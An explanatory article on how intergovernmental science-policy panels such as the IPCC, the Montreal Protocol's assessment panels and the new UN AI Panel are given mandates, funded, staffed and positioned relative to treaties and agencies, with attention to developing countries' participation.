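# Intergovernmental science-policy panels on AI: how they are given mandates and placed among existing bodies

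## What a science-policy panel is and what its founders must decide

A science-policy panel is a standing body that assesses existing research for governments but does not make rules. The best known, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), was created in 1988. Governments have created or agreed to create others for the ozone layer, biodiversity, chemicals and pollution, antimicrobial resistance (the growing ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them) and, in August 2025, artificial intelligence. Treaties, UN agencies and scientific bodies usually covered the field already, so the founders had to decide how the panel would relate to them as well as what it would do.

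A panel produces assessments, which are structured judgements of what published research shows, how certain it is and where experts disagree. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, define the term more broadly, as any formal effort to assemble knowledge and publish it in a form useful to decision makers, including projects that carry out new research. The IPCC works more narrowly. In February 2010 it stressed that it does no research itself and works from the available literature, most of it peer-reviewed, according to a report at the time by IISD, an institute that covers UN environmental meetings. Such a panel also does not commission studies to fill the gaps it finds, though identifying a gap may prompt others to fund them.

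A panel's reports must usually be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", a formula the IPCC (2010) applies to itself. A report may, for example, describe how a carbon tax would affect emissions and household budgets, but it may not tell a government to adopt one.

That limit separates a panel from a treaty's negotiating body, where states bargain and bind themselves. The separation is less clean than scientists like to claim. *Science Advice and Global Environmental Governance*, a book on the science committees that serve environmental treaties, notes that committees present themselves as insulated from politics while working at a scale where political pressure is inescapable. A regulator is different again, since it sets limits and punishes breaches. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances, controls their production and use; its Technology and Economic Assessment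 Panel only informs the parties about alternatives, as UNEP's *How science-policy bodies are driving solutions to planetary crises* (2024) explains. (UNEP is the UN Environment Programme.)

A laboratory that tests AI systems, such as the UK AI Security Institute, produces evidence, which a panel weighs along with evidence from other sources. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a ministerial decision created the institute in November 2023 without legislation, and its mandate shifted twice in 15 months. A national government can create and redirect its own laboratory this way, but a panel's mandate belongs to many governments, so it is slower to obtain and much harder to rewrite.

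### What makes governments use an assessment

Many sound reports go unread. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues proposed a test to predict which reports will influence decisions, and the journal article *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) restated it. An assessment is credible when its users believe it meets scientific standards, salient when it bears on a choice they face and arrives in time, and legitimate when they think the process was fair and took their interests and circumstances into account.

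Users judge all of these, and their judgements differ. The working paper gives the example of a state geological survey's assessment of an aquifer under the US Great Plains. State officials trust the assessment because the survey employs the best geologists and has had the work peer-reviewed, but landowners above the aquifer reply that those geologists do not know local conditions.

A serious enough shortfall in any one of these qualities can make the whole assessment fail. The standard example is the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s. Its main intended readers, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, had little interest in the questions the assessors had chosen and largely ignored it, and better science would not have changed that. Improving one quality can also damage another. Involving officials early makes the questions more useful, but it can make the answers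 look political. The US National Assessment of Climate Change dealt with this by first convening regional groups to set the agenda and later giving the analysis to a narrower set of experts. Sometimes a single step improves every quality, as when scientists from poorer countries join an assessment dominated by northern institutions and contribute both knowledge and questions that it lacked.

The evidence for the test consists of case studies, and Clark and colleagues say they were exploring propositions, not testing hypotheses. They also treat adequate levels of all three qualities as necessary but not sufficient for influence. One study in their volume attributes the growing influence of acid rain assessments in Central and Eastern Europe largely to political change around them, and little of it to changes in the assessments. *What can be learned from experience with scientific advisory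 bodies* similarly concludes that both institutional design and the nature of the problem matter, which means that founders control only some of the factors that determine how a panel fares.

### The founders' choices

A panel's founders have eight main choices to make. They set these out in the mandate, the founding text that defines what the panel may study, for whom, and what it must produce, or in the rules that come after it.

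The parent body is the organisation, assembly or treaty that creates the panel and to which it reports. A specialised agency can lend a new panel staff and contacts from the first day, but the panel also takes on the agency's habits and rivalries. A universal assembly gives every state a stake, but may not need the panel's advice for any particular decision. Founders also choose who joins the founding talks. In *Design Options for Building an Effective Independent Panel on Evidence for Action* (2025), a brief on the antimicrobial resistance panel, the Canadian research group Global Strategy Lab expects talks among states alone to go faster but leave the panel with narrower support.

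A panel with a broad scope attracts more members. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) relays advice from two researchers, Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, that a UN panel on AI should report on benefits as well as risks, to engage as many states as possible. But a broad scope also makes reports shallower and urgent findings harder to pick out. A narrow scope is quicker to cover but leaves gaps. *Strengthening the Science-Policy Interface in International Chemicals Governance* (Wang, Summerson and colleagues, 2019) mapped the bodies advising on chemicals and found that most dealt with specific, well-known pollution problems, while only some had a mandate to look for new ones.

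Founders must also decide whether a panel's members will be governments or only experts. The IPCC has 195 member governments, which govern it through a plenary, while scientists write the reports. Hughes describes the dispute over this arrangement in *Governments*, a chapter on the role of states in the IPCC. Many people inside the organisation think governments take the reports seriously because they are members. The political scientist Peter Haas sees government membership as an attempt to regain control of scientists who had pushed climate up the agenda too fast. Both may be right, since a government that took part has more trouble disowning the result but also had more chances to soften it. A panel of experts alone can be quicker and blunter, but ministries can shelve its work without consequence.

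When only experts sit on a panel, choosing them is the main way governments can still influence it. Governments and organisations nominate experts for the IPCC, and *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which wants a machine-learning conference to take on a similar role, attributes the IPCC's credibility to this deep government involvement. "Legitimacy" seems more accurate than "credibility", because the nominations reassure governments but scientists may suspect that governments pick uncontroversial candidates. The Global Strategy Lab suggests letting non-state bodies nominate up to a third of the experts, with quotas for region, gender and discipline. Quotas widen the range of views, though they can severely limit the choice of experts in fields where a few countries train most of the specialists.

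A panel's founders must decide whether its authors or governments approve the text of its reports. At the IPCC, governments and authors agree on the summary of each report through line-by-line approval, which makes it hard for governments to repudiate the summary later but also lets them weaken it before publication. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that the IPCC's consensus structure had exposed it to pressure from governments with an interest in low estimates of risk. They expected a body on AI risk to face similar pressure, because developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) have strong reasons to give low estimates of their systems' risks. If authors approve their own text, governments can't veto it, but there is also no assurance that any government has read it.

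A panel's secretariat matters more than it may seem. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* treats the agency's staff as go-betweens who help scientists reach a consensus and then help decision makers adopt or reject it. Housing a panel's staff in an existing agency saves money but gives that agency some influence over the panel's work. An independent office avoids this influence but needs its own funding every year.

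Founders must also decide who pays for the panel. The IPCC depends on donations from governments. Voluntary funding lets a panel start without a dispute over compulsory dues, but any donor can stop giving. Letting donors earmark their money, so that the panel can spend it only on activities they name, may bring in money the panel would not otherwise get, but donors could end up choosing the work programme. The Global Strategy Lab prefers a long-term trust fund with several public and philanthropic sources. It would limit company money to things like travel and dissemination, and accept it only after the panel has adopted rules on conflicts of interest.

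Finally, founders must decide how the panel will relate to existing bodies. Mandates often contain a non-duplication clause, which tells the new panel not to repeat those bodies' work. The clause reassures agencies that fear losing their role, but it also gives them grounds to object to anything the panel later proposes. Founders may even decide against a new panel. For chemicals, Wang and colleagues compared an intergovernmental panel with two alternatives: a small hub to coordinate existing bodies, and wider duties for the UN agencies in the field. They expected the panel to bring high credibility and public attention but to be costly, inflexible and slow. The hub would be lean but might struggle to get commitment. The agencies had experience and networks but limited resources, and their focus on policy could crowd out science.

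### Four places to put a panel

The choice of parent body largely fixes a panel's placement, and four placements recur.

A panel can sit inside a treaty, as the ozone panels do under the Montreal Protocol. Its readers are then known in advance and have decisions to make, so the panel needs little extra effort to make its work salient. But the treaty has to exist first, and the panel can generally cover only the treaty's subject.

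The IPCC operates under two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and UNEP, rather than under a treaty. Clark and colleagues describe it as informing the UN climate convention without a formal tie, although the principles that the IPCC (1998) adopted direct it to support the convention's process. This separation let the panel start before the convention existed, and it leaves room for findings that negotiators did not request and are free to ignore.

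If a panel sits directly under the General Assembly, no single agency owns it and every UN member has a claim on it. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the UN AI Panel in this position, with no treaty body to receive its reports.

Willing states can also act outside the UN, as the UK government did when it commissioned the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A few like-minded sponsors can move fast and choose a subject that a universal body would water down. But other states have no obligation to act on the findings, and the work continues only while the sponsors stay interested.

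Proposals for AI have not always distinguished these positions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested a Commission on Frontier AI to build scientific consensus and listed the climate, biodiversity and ozone bodies together as possible models. But a commission inside a treaty would have quite different readers from one alongside it.

### Duplication and redundancy

Existing bodies nearly always object that a new panel will duplicate their work. When two bodies give the same advice to the same users, they waste money and the time of a small pool of experts, and they make officials read everything twice. But overlap is a useful check if the bodies reach their conclusions independently, because comparing those conclusions may reveal a mistake by one of them.

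In climate science, separate groups build their own models, which act as a check on one another, and the IPCC synthesises the results into a single account. Participants in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* noted the appeal of this arrangement for AI. Pouget and Dennis recommend variety in the reports as well, with several complementary ones on AI written by varied contributors to reflect the priorities and expertise of different states. Having several reports may reduce the influence of each, since Clark and colleagues suggest, as one of their more speculative findings, that an assessment's influence depends on the competition it faces from other information. A government with two reports to choose from can also pick the more convenient one.

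It is more useful to ask whether the two bodies serve the same readers and could make different mistakes than whether they cover the same subjects. If they share authors, sources and sponsors, their agreement gives almost no extra reason to believe their findings.

The charge can also be a tactic in rivalry between institutions. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that UN entities with clashing mandates on AI compete for shrinking donor funding and lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates at the expense of others.

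### Why developing countries are wary

Shrinking funding is one reason poorer countries are often suspicious of a proposed panel. If donors pay for its secretariat, author meetings and plenaries from the same budgets that fund capacity building (the training, funding and data access that let poorer countries produce and use assessments), those countries receive a report but less of that support.

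Developing countries' older fear is that the panel will define the problem without them. In the IPCC's early years, participants from these countries questioned the absence of their scientists and perspectives. Bert Bolin, its first chair, conceded that many developing countries did not trust assessments they had no part in, and asked, "Don’t you think global credibility demands global representation?" Clark and colleagues introduce a study in which Frank Biermann starts by observing that global assessments of climate and biodiversity had far less influence in India than in developed countries.

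Travel funding helps developing countries take part in a panel, but less than its founders might hope. The IPCC set up a trust fund to bring one representative of each developing country to its plenaries and to bring appointed experts to authors' meetings. Hughes counted who spoke at the plenary in Busan, South Korea, in October 2010. Ten countries made 64 per cent of all interventions from the floor, and Saudi Arabia was the only developing country among them. One meeting is a small sample, but her explanation applies more widely. Delegates have influence when they know the procedures, return year after year and have the support of a ministry that has reviewed the drafts, and travel funding provides none of these.

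Relying on published research is a further obstacle to inclusion, because a panel that does so reproduces the geographic imbalances in publishing. Wang and colleagues list the low international visibility of work from developing countries among the barriers to inclusion in the field of chemicals, along with language and a shortage of experts. The Global Strategy Lab therefore doubts that quotas achieve much without travel support, paid time and training.

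These worries shape what developing countries ask for, which is sometimes a larger role for governments rather than more distance between science and politics. In the talks on the UN AI Panel, Oweke reports, their bloc wanted governments to keep some light guidance over the panel and to have a larger part in nominating experts, while the richer countries fervently opposed any channel for government influence. A country with few AI researchers has reason to see its government's seat as the surest way to be represented.

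## The ozone panels, placed inside a treaty

Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled what was causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The first controls were modest. They called for a freeze on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and propellants mainly responsible, and then a 50% cut by the end of the 1990s. The negotiators expected to revise these limits as knowledge improved, so they wrote expert review into the treaty.

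Article 6 of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, in the Ozone Secretariat's official text, requires the parties (member states and the European Union) to assess the control measures "beginning in 1990, and at least every four years thereafter". They must use the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each assessment, the parties must convene panels of experts and decide their membership and terms of reference. The panels then have a year to report.

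Article 6 requires governments to hold the review but not to change anything afterwards. The review has practical force because Article 2 lets the parties use these assessments to tighten the timetable for any substance already on the treaty's list. Such an "adjustment" binds every party, including any that opposed it, and takes effect six months after notification without ratification. Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In 1990 the parties used the faster adjustment process to schedule an end to CFC production and use by 2000, and in 1992 they used it again to move the date for developed countries forward to 1996.

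### Who assesses what

The parties started with four panels in 1989 and soon merged the ones on technology and economics, which left three.

According to *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026), from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the Scientific Assessment Panel reports every three or four years on the depletion of the ozone layer and related atmospheric science, and its co-chairs bring emerging issues to the parties' meetings. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies how the extra ultraviolet radiation caused by ozone depletion affects health, crops, ecosystems and materials, and how those effects interact with climate change.

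The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) assesses whether users can do without a substance, how soon and at what cost. Its Technical Options Committees each cover a sector, such as foams or the soil fumigant methyl bromide. Aircraft, for example, still carry halon 1301, a potent ozone-depleting gas, to put out fires because they lack effective alternatives, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). To decide whether it can safely ban halon, a government needs to know about the alternatives as well as the damage halon does to the ozone layer.

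TEAP also works closer to the negotiations than most scientific advisers do. IISD reported that at a working group of the parties in 2025, experts from the panel and its committees supported delegates as they negotiated draft decisions. This helps delegates avoid writing a rule that industry cannot carry out. But because the experts are present while governments trade concessions, it is harder for them to remain "policy-relevant, not policy-prescriptive" than it is for advisers who only submit a report.

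### From a request to a control: hydrofluorocarbons

Manufacturers adopted hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to replace CFCs and their successors, the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). HFCs do not deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and the Scientific Assessment Panel warned in its 2010 and 2014 reports that their growth could cancel much of the climate benefit of phasing out CFCs. Since 2009, small island states, and separately the United States, Canada and Mexico, had been proposing that the treaty control HFCs. Several developing countries resisted. Some argued that HFCs belonged under the climate convention, and governments in hot regions doubted that the alternatives would work in their summers.

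The second objection was technical, so the parties could send it to TEAP. They asked the panel for a series of reports on the availability, cost and performance at high outdoor temperatures of alternatives to ozone-depleting substances and HFCs. In November 2015 they made their last such request before the amendment, and the panel sent them updates during 2016. Meanwhile, the parties were considering four rival amendment proposals. The Ozone Secretariat's *Updated consolidation of the amendment proposals submitted by parties* (2016) set out, article by article, how each would change the treaty.

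In October 2016, the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which obliges them to phase down HFCs. In response to the argument about heat, they allowed countries with long periods of extreme heat to exempt certain types of cooling equipment for which no suitable alternative exists. They also told TEAP to review the alternatives in 2022 and every five years after that.

The panel's reports made this bargain easier to reach, but other factors also mattered. China and the United States had agreed in 2013 to work together on HFCs, and developing countries wanted assurances about money. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) states that almost all parties have met their initial targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda*, a news report of November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties have ratified the amendment. The Scientific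 Assessment Panel's 2022 assessment estimated that implementing it avoids 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

A more recent question has gone through the same cycle of requests and reports without leading to a new control. HFC-23 is a by-product of making a common refrigerant, and atmospheric measurements imply larger emissions than countries report. The parties asked for reports on these emissions in 2023 and again in 2024, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Presentations and statements* lists responses to the 2024 request from both the scientific and technology panels. The Ozone Secretariat reports that, after a further update in November 2026, the parties encouraged one another to share emissions data voluntarily and asked the scientific panel for more analysis. The panels can detect the discrepancy from atmospheric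 measurements, but identifying the factories responsible requires governments to open their records, which an assessment cannot force them to do.

### What developing countries obtained

The treaty gave developing countries more time from the start. Article 5 let those with low CFC consumption, below 0.3 kilograms per person a year, delay compliance by ten years. The Kigali Amendment kept the principle and divided it more finely:

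| Group | First step | Final HFC target |
|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% cut by 2036 |
| Most developing countries | Freeze in 2024 | 80% cut by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | Freeze in 2028 | 85% cut by 2047 |

China and India stayed out of the treaty at first, despite the extra time it gave developing countries, and wanted financial help as a condition of joining. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, and both countries joined within two years. Developed countries pay into the fund, which covers the agreed extra costs developing countries face in complying, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory to a different gas. Developed and developing countries hold seven seats each on its executive committee, and a decision that goes to a vote needs a majority of both groups. Donors therefore can't run the fund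 alone, and poorer members have a much stronger guarantee of influence than most panels give them.

The panels share posts as well, though less evenly. Under its terms of reference TEAP aims to draw about half its experts from developing countries. The four co-chairs of the Scientific Assessment Panel, whom NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) names, include Bonfils Safari of the University of Rwanda; one of the others works in Britain and two work for US government agencies. (NOAA is the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.)

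Developing countries also get an estimate of their needs from a body that neither they nor the donors control. The parties ask TEAP to calculate the funding requirement before each of the fund's three-year periods. For 2027–2029, they agreed on the terms of the study in November 2025. A TEAP task force produced the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) the following May, and delegates discussed it in July. In November, allAfrica reported from the final talks in Kigali that TEAP had put the need at between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion.

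The parties agreed on $695 million, of which $360 million is new money and $335 million is carried over from earlier contributions. The total is about 57 per cent of the panel's lowest figure and below the record $965 million for 2024–2026. Even the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that favours stronger controls, had asked only for a sum comparable to the previous one, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

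Governments disagreed about what the shortfall means. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reported that many delegates said the sum did not reflect real and growing needs, while the Ozone Secretariat calls the support "adequate" and points to the use of unspent funds. Donors can cite the $335 million carried over as evidence that the fund has not been short of cash in every respect. But the money may also be unspent because projects are slow, and those projects will still need funding. The panel's estimate gave developing countries a public figure against which to measure the outcome, though it did not get them the money.

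The parties had less success with measurement. The network of stations that monitor the atmosphere has gaps, particularly in the global South. The parties have discussed building more stations there, but in Kigali they could not agree on the arrangements for host countries. According to EcoPortal, potential hosts worried about legal liability and control of their data. The gaps seriously limit the scientific panel, because it can only assess observations that someone has paid to collect.

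### Industry experts on the technology panel

Many of the experts on TEAP and its committees work for, or advise, companies that make or use the substances under review. Critics see an obvious conflict of interest, because a manufacturer's employee may exaggerate how hard it is to give up a chemical or favour the substitute that the employer sells.

The risk is greatest where the panel's advice concerns exemptions. For methyl bromide, the treaty lets the parties allow continued production for uses they agree are "critical". Governments nominate these uses, often on behalf of their own farmers, and the Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee assesses whether a workable alternative exists. An expert with ties to growers or fumigant suppliers then helps judge a claim in which those businesses have a direct stake. Critics can also point to HFCs, though that evidence is weaker than it looks.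 Chemical companies sold HFCs as the answer to CFCs, and the treaty later had to control them too. But HFCs did solve the ozone problem, and their adoption doesn't show that company experts misled the panel.

Defenders of the arrangement reply that only companies know such things as whether a foam will insulate without a given gas or what it costs to refit a production line. Companies rarely publish this information, so an assessment limited to published research would often be out of date. Companies also have different interests. Electronics manufacturers, for instance, used a CFC solvent to clean circuit boards and wanted to know whether they could stop, whatever the solvent's makers preferred. When users, producers and sellers of rival substitutes sit on one committee with academics and officials, each has reason to challenge the others' exaggerations.

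The parties have added formal safeguards. Members serve in a personal capacity, and since 2012 they have worked under a code of conduct with rules on disclosing interests and stepping aside from particular discussions. The parties also make the final decision themselves.

On balance, the reply is convincing for sectors where technologies compete, but much less so where the few specialists all earn their living from the same product. Disclosure lets governments know that a member has an interest, but it doesn't give them an independent expert to replace that member. The ozone experience would therefore offer only limited reassurance to a panel advising on a young industry with few companies.

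### What the placement gives and what it costs

The parties can tell their panels exactly what to report on. A draft decision for their 2025 meeting, in an Ozone Secretariat document, asked TEAP for a report on used and unwanted refrigerants, including an estimate of the global quantity. It also named the national inventories to take into account and the meeting at which the report was due. A panel with such specific instructions is unlikely to answer a question that nobody asked, which was the failing of the Global Biodiversity Assessment.

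Overlap has been a small problem, because each panel has its own field and no other body advises the parties on their controls. HFCs, however, also fell within the IPCC's field. The parties to the two treaties therefore requested a joint report, which the IPCC and TEAP published in 2005. Cooperation was easier because each side advised the parties to a specific treaty, and the two groups could agree on a single request.

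The same closeness lets the parties scale back the panels' work when money is short. At Kigali they restructured TEAP's committee on medical and chemical uses, reduced reporting by the foams and methyl bromide committees to once every two years, and cut some in-person technical meetings. Some of this makes sense as old uses disappear. But the panels have no other parent body to support them if the parties cut too far, and they would also suffer if relations among the parties worsened. At a meeting in July 2026, a dispute over one committee seat raised the prospect of a vote. According to the Ozone Secretariat's draft report of the meeting, a vote would be the first failure of consensus in the Protocol's 40-year history.

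The subject is also narrow, though the parties can widen it. The Scientific Assessment Panel's 2026 assessment covers ozone-depleting substances, HFCs and the state of the ozone layer. It also covers stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, because the particles could affect ozone. The assessment's authors held their final meeting in Geneva in July. By early November 2026 NOAA had posted the executive summary and expected the full report at the end of the year and a guide for general readers in early 2027. The panel can explain what such particles would do to the stratosphere, but its mandate does not include judging the wider case for cooling the planet this way.

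The panels also came too late to help found the treaty. The science that led governments to negotiate in 1987 came from national agencies and earlier assessments, including a large one that NASA, WMO, UNEP and others sponsored in 1985. The three panels later helped strengthen the treaty's weak initial controls. They are good evidence that governments can use scientific advice to strengthen a treaty, but a similar panel on AI would have to start without one.

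## The climate panel, placed outside the treaty it informs

The WMO and UNEP founded the IPCC, the usual model in calls for an "IPCC for AI", four years before governments signed the UN climate convention. For its first two years, governments also used it to discuss what such a convention might contain. It ended up outside the treaty largely because some developing countries pressed to move those talks elsewhere.

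### Why governments wanted a panel of their own

In 1985, scientists meeting in Villach, Austria, concluded that the first half of the next century would bring a larger rise in global temperature than any in human history. UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, had just helped secure the first ozone convention and wanted one on climate next. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) describes what came of his effort, based partly on interviews with people who took part. Agrawala had himself worked for one of the IPCC's working groups in 1994–95.

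The first result was the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, which began in July 1986. The WMO, UNEP and the International Council of Scientific Unions, a non-governmental federation, each nominated two of the group's six members. The group had no budget and no specific list of questions to answer. It did not have to report to governments or to its sponsors' governing bodies. One observer compared its members to private consultants for the heads of the three organisations.

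One member of the group raised foundation money for two workshops in 1987, which produced a proposal to limit warming to 0.1°C per decade. Agrawala doubts that the science could support a general threshold of this kind, and he thinks scientists had no special authority to decide how much warming was tolerable. The group last met in 1990.

Tolba's request for action had divided the US government. The Department of Energy objected that the Villach report was not the work of government officials. The department also had its own assessment, which competed for the same scientists. The White House considered the evidence too weak to justify expensive policies. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department favoured a convention, but wanted governments to help settle the scientific disputes first.

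An intergovernmental assessment offered both sides something, because it gave officials a role and postponed costly action but also involved other governments, which made an eventual convention more likely. The WMO's Executive Council, under strong American influence, asked for an "intergovernmental mechanism" in mid-1987. The WMO invited governments to join in March 1988, and the panel first met that November. The council's decision came a year before the June 1988 Toronto conference that some accounts credit with creating the panel.

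*Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, suggests that the United States also wanted governments in charge so that it would have more control over any discussion of emission cuts. No other political forum for that discussion existed in 1988. The United States chaired the working group on responses to climate change and reportedly used the position to argue that further action was not urgent. Agrawala adds that both the WMO and the United States reportedly wanted to stop Tolba from dominating the climate issue as he had dominated ozone.

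Yet none of them got a panel it could control. Agrawala argues that the founders' interests diverged so much that they had to accept open procedures and an independent chair, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin. Bolin's reputation then attracted other prominent scientists, who made the panel harder to influence. *Origin and Design* suggests another reason, that governments may have left the working groups on science and impacts alone while they argued about policy in the group on responses. Both explanations are plausible but hard to test on a single case.

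### Thin participation and the special committee

Only 14 countries from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, attended the panel's first plenary. The WMO had wanted a panel small enough to work efficiently, and the members at first planned a small core for each working group. They dropped that plan in 1989, when it became clear that small cores would exclude most developing countries.

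The same year they set up a Special Committee on the Participation of Developing Countries, chaired by the French diplomat Jean Ripert, with members from four other developed countries and five developing ones. Its August 1990 report named five obstacles: too little information about the problem, poor channels for spreading it, few trained scientists, weak coordination between ministries, and lack of money. The IPCC could act quickly on the lack of money. In 1989 it had already spent about $254,000 on 85 trips by experts from developing countries, and such travel later took up almost half of its trust fund's annual budget.

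The number of non-OECD countries attending plenaries rose fast, to 48 in 1990 and 98 in 1995. New rules in 1993 required every chapter of the second assessment to have at least one lead author from a developing country, and gave each working group two chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

Writing teams changed more slowly. Agrawala found that only a handful of the scientists who led chapters of the second assessment came from developing countries. By the IPCC's count, developing countries and economies in transition (mostly former communist states) supplied 37 per cent of authors and editors for the fifth assessment and 44 per cent for the sixth. The share is just over half for the seventh, now in preparation, according to the Reuters report *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026).

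These shares slightly overstate the change, since economies in transition are not all poor. They also cover only people, not the research those people have to work with. Agrawala complained in 1997 that the IPCC drew global conclusions from data on a few developed countries. India's representative, Thiagarajan Jayaraman, made a related complaint to Reuters in 2026, saying that the models behind the IPCC's emission scenarios neglect rich countries' past emissions and poor countries' need to develop.

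Taking part in the IPCC can train scientists, though mainly in countries that already have some. A Cuban author told Agrawala that work on IPCC teams and workshops had helped train more than 50 Cubans, but he thought the country's existing level of education had made this possible.

### How the treaty talks left the panel

Soon after the first plenary, a UN General Assembly resolution proposed by Malta gave the panel a second job. Besides assessing the science, impacts and possible responses, it was to help identify elements for a future convention. The WMO and UNEP then formed a small task force to turn the panel's ideas into measures that governments could accept. Tolba hoped to repeat the informal expert talks that had produced the ozone convention and to keep the climate talks out of the General Assembly, where he expected them to become more political.

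Many African governments supported the panel, but several large developing countries, especially Brazil and Mexico, distrusted this arrangement. They had played little part in the IPCC's first assessment, and they saw climate policy as a question of development that technical agencies should not settle. They pressed for the General Assembly to take over, and the United States eventually agreed. In 1990 the Assembly created its own Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee, which first met in February 1991 and finished the convention in time for governments to sign it in June 1992.

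The separation of science from negotiation, which people now tend to admire as good design, resulted from a struggle over who would write the treaty. Developing countries got a forum where every UN member had a seat. The IPCC lost its role in drafting the treaty but kept its access to the negotiations, and Bolin addressed every session of the committee. Ripert, the committee's first chair, later told Agrawala that the convention would "definitely not" have been possible without the IPCC. He knew the negotiations as well as anyone, but he had also worked inside the IPCC, and his claim cannot be tested.

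### The convention's own scientific body

The convention's Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice overlaps very little with the IPCC, although both advise on climate science. The subsidiary body's members are government delegates, and they do not review the research literature. They receive the IPCC's reports, discuss what the findings mean for the treaty, and prepare conclusions for the annual conference of the parties. They can also ask the IPCC for further work.

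Requests to the IPCC have sometimes worked well. The convention requires countries to publish inventories of their greenhouse gas emissions, compiled using comparable methods. The IPCC was already developing such methods with the OECD, and the negotiators accepted its offer to supply them. The negotiators also asked for material on three scientific questions before the parties' first conference in March 1995, and the IPCC delivered it in a special report a year before its full assessment.

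But the IPCC has its own members and work plan, so it can refuse requests. Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, who chaired the negotiating committee after Ripert, complained in 1994 that the IPCC had told him it could not deliver products at a client's request. It had postponed a workshop on the convention's objectives from April to October, too late for the negotiators' August meeting. The parties to the Montreal Protocol have this problem less often because they instruct their own panels.

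The IPCC responded by holding regular meetings between its officers and the treaty's, and by producing shorter documents. Special reports on a single subject took one or two years. Technical papers took about six months and drew on assessments that governments had already approved, so they did not need another round of line-by-line approval.

### From outline to approved sentence

A full assessment takes five to seven years. Experts first draft outlines for three reports, which cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and ways to limit warming. Governments approve the outlines in plenary. They also elect the IPCC's bureau, the scientists who lead the work, as the InterAcademy Partnership's *Climate change assessments* points out. The bureau then selects authors from the nominations it receives, based on expertise and a balance of region, gender and discipline.

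Governments can therefore influence a report before it is written. In early 2025, IPCC vice-chair Diana Ürge-Vorsatz complained that some delegates had challenged, replaced or deleted terms such as "fossil fuels" and "Paris Agreement" in the working documents for the outlines, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025).

Authors send a first draft to outside experts, and a later draft to the same experts and all member governments. About 700 experts from 58 countries reviewed the first draft of the 1995 report on impacts, with 20 to 60 reviewing each chapter. Agrawala found weaknesses in this process. American industry lobbyists submitted identical comments as individuals, through organisations and as part of the US government's review, which made a minority view look common. Reviewers who agreed with a passage rarely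 wrote to support it.

In the last step, governments approve only the summary for policymakers line by line, with authors present to object to wording that the chapters do not support. Governments accept the long chapters as a whole.

The best-known change came in Madrid in November 1995. The draft summary on the physical science had stated that the balance of evidence suggested an "appreciable" human influence on climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected, and after a long argument the meeting settled on "discernible". The new word implied less about the size of the effect but still meant that scientists could detect one. According to Agrawala, the sentence still defined the whole second assessment and gave governments and environmentalists a rallying cry for a binding treaty.

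Developing countries, as well as oil producers, use the approval stage. A chapter for the 1995 report on economics and policy valued a human life at $1.5 million in OECD countries and $150,000 in developing ones. The report failed to win approval in July 1995, the first time this had happened to the IPCC. Agrawala suspects the authors could ignore critical reviews because nobody could compel them to respond. One reason he gives for keeping the plenary is that many developing countries have no other place to ask openly what happened to their experts' comments.

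### Does approval bind anyone?

Critics say that consensus makes the reports slow and timid. They are right about speed. Even the historian Weart (2013), an admirer, calls the process "notoriously long and labor-intensive" in *Creating the IPCC*. The record on timidity is mixed. Agrawala concedes that negotiated summaries often contain only the least that everyone can accept, in heavily hedged language, but he considers their modest conclusions far easier to defend than the bolder proposals from the 1987 workshops. Some of the caution was warranted because the evidence on impacts and policies was much less certain than the evidence on warming.

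Defenders reply that the delay secures governments' commitment. Once governments have accepted a report, they all recognise its findings as a factual basis, according to the German news agency dpa in the Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimawandel* (2026). Ripert also thought taking part had educated many officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate.

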